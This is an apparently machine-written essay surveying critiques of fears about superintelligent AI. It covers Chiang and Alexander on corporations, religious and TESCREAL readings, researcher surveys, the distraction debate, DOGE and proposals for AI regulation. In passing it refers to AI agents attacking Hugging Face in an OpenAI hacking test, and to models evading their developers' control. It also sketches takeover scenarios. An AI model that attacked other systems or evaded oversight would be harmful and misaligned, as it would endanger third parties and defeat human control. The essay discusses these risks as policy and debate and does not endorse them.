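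The likeness Chiang cares about most is that corporations and the imagined machines both lack "insight", which psychologists define as the ability to recognise one's own condition. Most adults can step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Chiang used to find it odd that the machines could solve problems no human could solve but never did this, until he realised that corporations don't do it either. The people in charge of corporations presumably could, but under capitalism they learn to replace their own judgement of what is good with the market's. He concludes that technologists who try to imagine superintelligence come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism", and that they have unconsciously modelled the thing they fear on themselves.

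His evidence is the resemblance itself and the claim that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expect an AI to stop at nothing because they never stopped at anything themselves. He compares people who have the fear with someone who doesn't only once, and that comparison weakens his case. He rejects the idea that the warnings are a ploy to distract the public from how Google and Facebook make their money, because Mark Zuckerberg, who would benefit from such a ploy, is "pretty complacent" about AI. But Zuckerberg's company had the motto "Move fast and break things", so if ruthless businessmen fear AI because they see themselves in it, he should be one of the most frightened.

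Another, simpler explanation for the resemblance is that rationalists took their picture of an ideal agent from the same theory that economists have long used to model firms and consumers as maximisers. A machine built on that picture would look like a textbook firm even if the person imagining it, like Bostrom, had never run a business.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, replied the following month in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepts the resemblance and generalises it. Evolution optimises for reproduction, politics for electability and capitalism for money. Corporations and future superintelligences are both non-human optimisers, so they will probably share some features. One is that they can know what people value without acting on it. Everyone who works at Facebook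 knows that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, but Facebook has no incentive to use that knowledge.

Alexander first objects that the resemblance can't show that AI fears are absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars because the same process would power both, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that we will therefore never have fusion power. If anything, the existence of stars is a reason to think fusion power is possible.

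His second objection concerns projection, in which people attribute their own traits to others to avoid thinking about them. Alexander is very reluctant to diagnose it in patients he doesn't know well. He describes a patient who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. To show how easy such diagnoses are, Alexander makes some up for famous scientists. In one, superstar physicists suck money away from the arts, so they imagined stars that suck in everything nearby. In another, Watson and Crick worked closely as a pair, so they pictured DNA as two intertwined strands. Yet black holes and DNA are both real. If a method can produce a plausible story about any belief, true or false, we learn nothing when it produces one about a particular belief.

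Alexander's last objection is that the idea didn't come from Silicon Valley. He traces it to Bostrom in Oxford and to Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. He adds that the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before any technology tycoon did. He also argues that a community's faults don't disprove its warnings, just as Hollywood's serious problem with sexual harassment doesn't make its celebrities wrong about global warming.

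He is right that the idea didn't start with the rich, since Good had published it in the 1960s. But his order of events is partly wrong. Peter Thiel was matching donations to Yudkowsky's institute in the winter of 2005–06, several years before Chalmers wrote about the Singularity and eight years before Hawking's warning. The extropian movement, in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part, was also Californian.

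### What Chiang was arguing

Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. A commenter called komponisto summarised Chiang's argument as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons technology billionaires think AI is. That could be true whether or not AI is dangerous too, so Chiang would not need to show that the fear is mistaken. Another reader agreed and proposed worrying about both. Salon's *Ted Chiang examines how Silicon Valley has become its own worst nightmare* (2017) had described the essay in a similar way, as being about whether predatory capitalism might destroy life on Earth.

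This reading fits most of the essay. Chiang's main worry is the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. But he also writes that although the doomsayers' fears are probably genuine, "that doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that nobody needs to worry about DeepMind. These are claims about AI as well, so Alexander was entitled to answer them.

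The essay contains three reasons for that claim that don't depend on projection. One is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems. A commenter replied that if it could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would make most of them seem safe. This reply assumes that someone picks the form at random, which was Goertzel's complaint about other arguments. Two better replies are that a theorem-proving machine might use human atoms to build itself a bigger brain, and that even a harmless superintelligence wouldn't stop somebody else from building a harmful one.

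The next reason is that AI could still do little in the physical world in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had become the world's best Go player in days, but its methods weren't useful there, and no robot could walk into a stranger's kitchen and scramble some eggs. This was a sensible point about timing, but it matters less for machines that act through computer networks, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

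The last reason is insight. Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberries is in nobody's interest, including its own. His own description of corporations undermines this, because they are full of people capable of insight, yet by his account the companies don't act on it because nothing rewards them for doing so. If the capacity for insight doesn't restrain a company, there is little reason to assume it would restrain a machine. Alexander's Facebook example makes nearly the same point, so the two writers agree about corporations and differ mainly about whether machines would be any better.

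### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but benzene does have a ring. Similarly, a billionaire might fear AI because of a guilty conscience and still be right.

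The origins of beliefs do matter when people use other people's beliefs as evidence, which nearly everyone has to do with a subject as technical as AI. In Bayesian terms, someone's belief in a claim is evidence for it to the extent that the person would be more likely to believe it if it were true than if it were false. To take invented figures, suppose you initially give a claim a 10 percent chance of being true. A careful expert would have an 80 percent chance of coming to believe it if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false, a ratio of four to one.

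| Who believes the claim | Probability you should give it |
|---|---|
| Nobody you know of | 10% |
| One careful expert | 31% |
| Three careful experts who reached it independently | 88% |
| Three experts, two of whom copied the first | 31% |
| Three people who would believe it whether or not it were true | 10% |

The last row shows the effect of a successful psychological explanation. If Musk would fear AI whatever the facts were, his fear is no evidence of danger, and the probability returns to the original 10 percent. To push it lower, a critic would have to show that people are more likely to have the fear when the danger isn't real, and Chiang doesn't try to. His explanation also gives no reason for doubt to someone who has worked through the arguments about goals and control without relying on Musk's opinion.

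The fourth row is more threatening to the rationalists. Many people appear to have reached the same conclusion about AI, but how strongly their agreement supports it depends largely on how many of them reached it independently. To show that they didn't, a critic needs facts about who taught and paid whom, and the religious explanation includes more of these facts than Chiang's.

### Sects and salvation

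Farrell (2023) published *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism* in The Economist in December, six months after his essay with Shalizi. It begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago. Isaac Newton would be its chief saint, and a 21-member "Council of Newton" would direct the sciences. Hayek later described with some glee how this "religion of the engineers" broke up into feuding sects. Farrell sees two such sects in AI, one that worships progress and another that is terrified of godlike machines.

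Farrell republished the article as *The Singularity is Nigh!* and kept its comparisons with Christianity. He says rationalists argue about superhuman minds the way medieval philosophers argued about angels, with amateur game theory in place of Aristotle. He also cites Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it was possible but didn't help build it. He calls it a modern Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet.

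Most of his evidence is about vocabulary, and it is much stronger for the first sect than for the second. The investor Marc Andreessen uses the words "we believe" 113 times in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and lists patron saints. The founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, calls it a "meta-religion". The basilisk comes from the frightened side, but Yudkowsky deleted that post in 2010, and it was never a common reason for expecting extinction. The engineer Anthony Levandowski had a church of AI, which he closed in 2021. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he announced its return in November 2023 and claimed that a couple of thousand people were joining him. They hope the machines will help and guide them, which is the opposite of what MIRI expects.

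The science journalist Adam Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology, makes the case in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the book, quotes his phrase "ideology of technological salvation" for the idea that if people align AI and avert the apocalypse, technology will take care of everything else. Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* attributes the stronger word "religion" to him. In an interview, *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), Becker calls it "almost a religious faith". He thinks it offers believers meaning, moral absolution and an escape from every limit, including death, and convinces them that whatever makes them rich is also good for humanity.

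Becker's most concrete evidence is physical. He points out that if energy use grows by 3 percent a year, as he believes it has for centuries, people will run out of Earth's energy in a couple of hundred years and of the sun's about a thousand years later. The time needed to grow by a factor F is

t = ln F / ln 1.03

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 8,500 times as much, 170,000 terawatts, reaches the Earth as sunlight. At the assumed growth rate, our use would match that sunlight in roughly 300 years and the sun's whole output about 730 years later. Becker's rough figures are therefore about right, and they are a good argument against expecting endless growth. But they weaken the hope much more than the fear, because a machine could take control of one planet without coming anywhere near these limits.

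Farrell is more generous than Becker to the people they both criticise. He considers them far from stupid and mostly sincere, and he compares them to Max Weber's Calvinists. Weber argued that the fear of damnation made Calvinists work and save, which helped create modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that an irrational vision of AI may similarly have led people to fund models that work but would otherwise have looked too speculative.

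### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, offer the broadest account. They group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. Singularitarians expect the Singularity to help bring about a utopia, and cosmists expect people to merge with their technology and spread through space. Longtermists, whose movement grew out of effective altruism, give great moral weight to the people who might live in the far future.

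*The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru and Torres published in 2024 through Gebru's research institute, DAIR, is mainly about why companies want AGI and how it became a dominant goal in AI. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read the writings of the movement's leading figures, journalists' investigations of its money and histories of eugenics. They found that the seven TESCREAL ideologies have shared ancestors and members, believe in both a paradise and an apocalypse, are preoccupied with IQ, and have received tens of billions of dollars from current and former billionaires. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because engineers can only design tests for a defined purpose.

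The movement's eugenic ancestry is partly documented. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), Torres also cites a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom once sent to the extropian list, and a passage in which Bostrom worries that less intellectually talented people will have more children. This history is a good reason to be careful about letting the movement decide what counts as humane aims for a machine, though it isn't evidence that a machine would be safe. It might also explain why so many of the movement's arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, an assumption that needs defending wherever it came from.

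The label is less precise than it looks, because Torres defines it in two ways in the same article. At first, a TESCREAList is someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, which must mean at least four of the seven ideologies. Later, it is anyone "linked to more than one". By the second definition, an extropian who is also a cosmist and an effective altruist who is also a longtermist both qualify, although they share no ideology on the list.

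Torres describes all of this as a secular religion in which AGI will be either a God that people build or a demon. The reasoning does resemble Pascal's wager in one respect, because the stakes are so high that the likelihood of the danger hardly matters, and so evidence stops mattering too. Torres quotes a calculation by Bostrom that starts from a 1 percent chance of 10⁵² future digital lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth more than a hundred billion times a billion human lives. (The product is actually 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times that figure.)

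Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that this isn't why people worry about AI. The people who worry generally expect very capable systems before 2100, and nobody reorganises their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers treat arguments like Bostrom's as a paradox and try to resolve it. Brennan is right that the number of future people can affect how much a risk matters but not how likely it is. A few percent chance of AI killing everyone now alive would be reason enough to worry.

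Brennan also thinks the label identifies some shared beliefs. A medieval peasant would notice at once that Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech. Similarly, an outsider can see that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think human minds aren't special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But people can accept one of these ideas without the others, and effective altruists who worry about AI often reject transhumanism. On religion, Brennan notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

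There are now many explanations of why people hold this fear. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, blames an obsession with death and a modern fear of a "techno-deity". Compact argues that the idea of superhuman machines has naturally become prominent given the economic order, and notes that technology industry leaders are the most captivated by it. Chiang blames the habits of billionaires, and Torres blames the loss of traditional faith. Each explanation sounds plausible, as Alexander's parodies would lead one to expect.

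The charge that the fear is religious can be tested in part by whether believers change their minds when the evidence changes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) suggest in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they don't, and complain that the AI safety community has a central figure in Yudkowsky but no central argument that a critic could answer. Yudkowsky did reverse his own view once, although this set back his plans somewhat. His present theory is harder to test, because good behaviour by today's models can hardly count against it. This fault in the theory need not be religious, since an atheist with no interest in immortality could have made the same mistake.

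### Evidence, money and teachers

Farrell's 2025 review helps the critics more when it says that AI companies have close to a monopoly on data about what the newest systems can do than when it compares people to alchemists. Farrell also cites research by Ilan Strauss and others, who found that Google DeepMind's papers have more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. Outsiders therefore judge AI largely on results that companies chose to release. It isn't obvious which way this biases them. A company may want its models to look powerful, which could feed the fear, but it also has good reason to keep quiet about models that misbehave.

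Funding can create agreement without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation pays only for research into catastrophic AI, people who conclude that the danger is small will tend to move on to other work, and those who remain will agree with each other. According to Farrell, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found that effective altruists built up the field of AI safety around the problem of alignment. This is a good reason not to assume that AI safety researchers who agree reached their views independently. Sceptics' views call for the same caution. Barnett and his co-authors wrote their essay for Mechanize, their own company, after critics said its work would destroy the world.

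Shared training matters for the same reason. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field" and says most people in it probably chose the work because of him in some way. This puts many of them close to the fourth row of the table. But the review adds that MIRI has become increasingly isolated and regards the rest of the field as deluded. People who simply copied their teacher would not disagree with him so much. Arc reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares above 95 percent, and few of their colleagues are nearly that sure.

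### Who else shares the fear

Surveys of AI researchers in general are a better test of the phrase "Silicon Valley rationalists", and AI Impacts has run several. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One question asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, which covers both the destruction and the displacement in the Economist essay. The median answer was 5 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The group's 2016 survey, conducted before language models worked well, had also found a median of 5 percent for an extremely bad outcome.

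The survey has weaknesses, and its exact figure of 5 percent deserves little weight. Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't take part would have answered zero, 6 to 8 percent of those invited would still have given the danger at least a one in ten chance. AI Impacts also has close ties to the rationalists. The most serious problem is that the answers aren't stable. Respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every occupation, although the two events are nearly the same.

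The survey shows that a substantial minority of researchers take the danger seriously, but few are as certain as MIRI. Moving from 5 percent to 99.5 percent means going from odds of 19 to 1 against to 199 to 1 in favour. That would take evidence nearly 3,800 times more likely to turn up if Yudkowsky were right than if he were wrong, and the typical researcher evidently hasn't seen such evidence.

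Some of the best-known people in the field are also frightened. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both work in Canada and were building neural networks long before LessWrong existed. In May 2023 they signed a one-sentence statement, along with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely. He said he used to think machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

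LeCun disagrees with them completely. He told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI taking over the world were a projection of human nature onto machines, which extends Chiang's diagnosis of billionaires to everyone. He worked for Meta at the time, so a reader who discounts Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company should discount LeCun's reassurance too. Farrell adds that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubt that current approaches will lead to self-improving AGI any time soon. In a survey the association published in 2025, about three-quarters of 475 respondents thought that scaling up those approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could doubt that this one method will work and still put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent.

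The critics respond to all these names by arguing that people steeped in the idea founded the laboratories and then spread it. Farrell writes that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI because they believed the Singularity was near, and persuaded rich people in Silicon Valley to fund it. In the Truthdig article, Torres claims more cautiously that longtermists were partly responsible for OpenAI and DeepMind, citing Jaan Tallinn's early investment in DeepMind.

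This answer works well for the executives. Amodei has known these ideas for years, and he also fits the critics' portrait in warning of havoc while hoping that AI will cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. His fear and Altman's should probably not count as two separate discoveries. The answer is weaker for Hinton and Bengio, because hearing an argument and deciding that it is right is different from copying it. They had surely heard the rationalists' arguments by 2023, but they had also dismissed or postponed the danger for most of their careers, and admitting it meant criticising their own life's work.

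Some people who reject the rest of the bundle share the fear. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that if technology keeps developing at its present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which would last longer than the conditional halt MIRI asks for.

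## Whether the fear draws attention away from existing institutions

Critics of the rationalists often make the distraction charge, which is that talk of machines destroying humanity leads people to neglect the harm that companies and governments already do with AI. The fear could have this effect even if it is sincere and correct. Some critics mean that the public worries less about existing harm, and others mean that less money and fewer laws go toward addressing it. Many add that the talk serves the AI companies. One of these claims can be true while the others are false. For example, voters could stay worried about biased hiring software while ministers spend the budget on something else.

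James O'Sullivan, a digital humanities lecturer at University College Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) that when people debate extinction, realities such as the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates "dissolve into background noise". He also thinks that regulation increasingly favours hypothetical future systems, and that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves indispensable. The journal Nature had already made the complaint about attention in a 2023 editorial, which concluded: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that passage.

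### Public concern after five headlines

The claim about public concern is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans, for a total of 10,800.

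Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. The first experiment asked how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third asked all three questions.

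The headlines about existential risk frightened people a little, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If this fear distracted people from immediate harms, the headlines would also have lowered concern about those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
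|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The values in the table include a correction for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without it, three or four tests would look significant at the usual 5 percent level even if the headlines had no effect.

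Only one of the seven changes is in the direction the charge predicts. It just misses the usual level of significance, and the June experiment did not reproduce it. Calculations from the published figures show that the June result for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a large distraction but not a small one. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read.

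The experiments have limits, though. By 2024 everyone in them, including the control group, had probably seen many headlines about doom, so the study measures the effect of reading five more. Participants could also rate both kinds of danger highly, whereas newspapers and parliamentary committees have limited space and time to divide between them. The experiments also could not detect a foundation moving a grant or a lobbyist rewriting a bill.

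Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the study. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

Public concern about extinction may be too weak to distract people from existing institutions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy groups and a communications agency, argue in a preprint that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long. They find that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a self-interested reason to talk about present harms.

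### Who gets the money and the laws

O'Sullivan's evidence about law comes from three governments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, which became the AI Security Institute. The European Union's AI Act regulates present harms but also has a section on systemic risks from general-purpose models. A House of Lords committee shared some of his concern. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it said exaggerated fears for human survival must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out catastrophe.

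These examples show governments attending to future systems, but they are weak evidence that this diverted attention from existing institutions. The AI Act addresses both concerns in one law. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared, ending its duties on large models along with its other provisions.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence fairly soon, thinks catastrophic risk gets less attention than AI's more immediate harms. In an appendix to its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group claims that papers on matters such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences. It also notes that Microsoft reported more than 400 people in its responsible AI division in 2024, while a 2022 forecast implied about 500 researchers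 worldwide on catastrophic risk by 2025, a quarter of them (about 125) in companies. The group adds that most state bills on AI deal with matters like privacy and child pornography, and that no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law as of mid-2025.

AI Futures has a stake in these figures, gives no source for the ten-to-one ratio, and relies on an old forecast for the figure of 125. Its count of zero laws also seems to leave out Europe. Even so, the ten-to-one ratio would have to be very wrong for present harms to be short of researchers.

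But a ratio cannot show whether the fear diverted money or effort that would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets, in which case research on biased software has lost nothing. It has lost something if a young computer scientist who would have studied policing algorithms now studies superintelligence, even if it still has ten times as many people. To find out, someone would have to follow donors and researchers over time and compare their choices with what similar people did before the fear became prominent. O'Sullivan is probably right that money shapes what researchers study, but he doesn't show what they gave up.

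### What the companies gain

O'Sullivan argues that AI companies deliberately use the fear for their own benefit, a sleight of hand he calls "neither accidental nor benign". In his account, executives describe a terrible danger and then present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it. That role requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people, all of which suit the companies. Each company can then justify going faster by pointing to a less careful rival.

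The warnings could plausibly raise AI companies' share prices, since a technology that might end the world sounds valuable. But companies that make smoke alarms also gain from the fear of fire, which is a real danger. To show that the warnings are a strategy, O'Sullivan would need evidence of what executives say in private, or evidence that the warnings stop whenever they start to cost money.

O'Sullivan's closest example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the rhetoric of superintelligence serves power but gives way when it conflicts with capital. That is a fair reading, but many rationalists also complain that OpenAI's commercial interests overrode its stated mission. Fear of superintelligence also leads Yudkowsky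 and Soares to demand a halt that would end OpenAI's main business.

The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar verdict on the companies while assuming that they are sincere. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. He thinks people at OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless believe that humanity's fate depends on winning the race to build one, and that people who believe this care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares OpenAI's hacking test to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one gets far enough without crashing to win a contest.

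Newport relies partly on unnamed sources, and he acknowledges that OpenAI's planned share offering may have played a part. His explanation still fits the behaviour better than pure cynicism does, because a company that saw the danger only as good publicity would gain little from a real attack on another firm. Although he thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, he ends by calling for outside intervention in how these companies work, which is close to what many people who fear it want.

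### Expecting AGI and dismissing officials

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi make the most specific charge of damage to an existing institution. They write that speculative arguments about AGI "helped inspire" the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the project through which Elon Musk cut the American civil service in 2025. Someone who believes that officials exist to carry out a leader's programme, and that machines will soon do this better, would see the officials as a temporary expense.

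Their most direct evidence is one conversation. Shortly after Trump won a second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE whether dismissing many experts would harm national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote a paper on how AGI might transform government, wrote enthusiastically of "DOGEmaxing", which included letting software "eat the state". In March 2025, Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicted that up to millions of AI agents would readily obey managers' orders. He noted that this was happening just as Republicans were promoting the theory of a unitary executive, in which the president holds executive power absolutely. Farrell and Shalizi add that Ball's politics are more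 complicated than the passage suggests.

The conversation came before the cuts, so it could have influenced them, but it involved one unnamed person who may not have made any of the decisions. Ball's essay appeared after DOGE had been at work for weeks, and it shows only that an influential person found the two ideas compatible, not that one led to the other. Conservatives had also wanted a smaller civil service for decades before language models became widely known. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge "many overlapping causes" and say that speculation about AGI is not solely to blame.

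Their claim plausibly explains why some people were unworried by the loss of expertise, but it hasn't been shown to explain why the cuts happened. Evidence that it does would include internal staffing plans that assumed automation, or a comparison across agencies showing that the deepest cuts fell on work that planners expected AI to take over, whether or not AI can actually do that work.

Even if the claim is right, it counts more against optimism about AGI than against fear of it, because the person in the conversation expected AGI and was relaxed about it. Anyone who thought a machine might try to seize control in 2026 would presumably have wanted more national security experts, not fewer. Optimists and people who fear AGI both assume it is near, so critics can fairly blame that assumption, but the two groups would give very different advice about what to do with a ministry.

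### Resilience and its critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the best-developed alternative to the rationalists' programme. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, likens AI to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have large effects over decades, at a pace that institutions can mostly follow.

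They mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. For instance, they would counter fraudulent emails with filters, safer browsers and trained staff, because no restriction on a model can stop it from writing a polite message. They would counter biological weapons by restricting dangerous materials and equipment, which also stops terrorists who never use AI. They also want to protect a free press and fair labour markets, increase technical expertise in government and fund more research on how people actually misuse AI.

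They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and that enforcement would have to become ever harsher as costs fell. If many applications depended on one company's model, a flaw in it would expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Windows computers around the world.

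Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the two camps can simply compromise. If AI is normal, open models spread power and help defenders, while central control does the reverse. If it isn't, open models might release something uncontrollable, a risk that central control would reduce. They also don't think probabilities can decide the matter, because there are no similar past events and no reliable model from which to calculate the risk. If one forecaster says 10 percent and another says 0.1 percent, a cost-benefit calculation would justify a hundred times more sacrifice under the first estimate. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

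AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely. The middle half of predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 to 40 percent, yet nobody proposes ignoring the risk. The group adds that in early March 2020 some people dismissed predictions of a coronavirus pandemic because they depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan. It accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of similarly treating great uncertainty as safety. It also notes that they worry about AI eroding social trust, for which there is no precise model either.

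This reply is convincing on uncertainty but answers the point about freedom less well, because preparing for a pandemic and licensing a technology impose very different burdens on people who don't believe in the danger. AI Futures agrees that email filters stop ordinary criminals, but it compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, which a good password won't stop. The comparison is apt only if such a machine is coming, so the disagreement still depends on how capable AI will become.

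AI Futures also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving corporate ones alone. It describes its opponents as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

### What both sides would require of companies

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground is hard to find. But in November 2025 Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with three members of AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. Both sides want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such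 as nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only one side expects an explosion.

These measures work against both kinds of harm. The same legal protection covers an engineer who reports that a model is evading its controls and one who reports that a hiring tool rejects women. An official who understands AI can inspect either system. For policies like these, the idea that the two dangers compete for a fixed amount of attention is mostly wrong.

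California has put some of this into law. A more ambitious safety bill united its opponents in 2024, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall, and the governor vetoed it. Its narrower successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and protect employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage. The legislature took the rationalists' fear seriously enough to define it, and it gave enforcement to an existing institution, the state attorney general's office. However, the law does not require independent audits, one of the main points on which the two camps agree.

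An international halt is much further from what Narayanan and Kapoor would accept. Their doubts about enforcing nonproliferation apply fully, because every country with advanced chips would have to take part and submit to inspection. Their objection about concentrated power applies less, since a halt would bind the leading companies along with everyone else. Governments would need inspectors who know where the chips are and what companies are training on them, and the shared proposals on transparency and expertise would help supply them. The camps would still disagree about a system that passed inspection. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat the result as a reason to let a company sell it, but Yudkowsky and Soares could not, because they think inspectors can safely test only systems too weak to take over.

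## Artificial intelligence inside markets and states

Several writers in or near the rationalist community see the fear of AI and the fear of markets and bureaucracies as largely the same. They describe a disaster caused by competition between firms and between governments, which AI would make worse by doing work that now requires people. Every AI system might pass inspection and the disaster could still happen, because inspectors test systems one at a time.

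### Competition that nobody controls

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who replied to Chiang, gave this view its best-known image in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children, and Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" uses the name for the machinery of modern life. Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He doesn't think a demon does, but he explains, in a passage reprinted in *Notes From Moloch*, that imagining the system as a person makes it more obvious that it isn't one. Shalizi's "drive" without a purpose is nearly the same idea.

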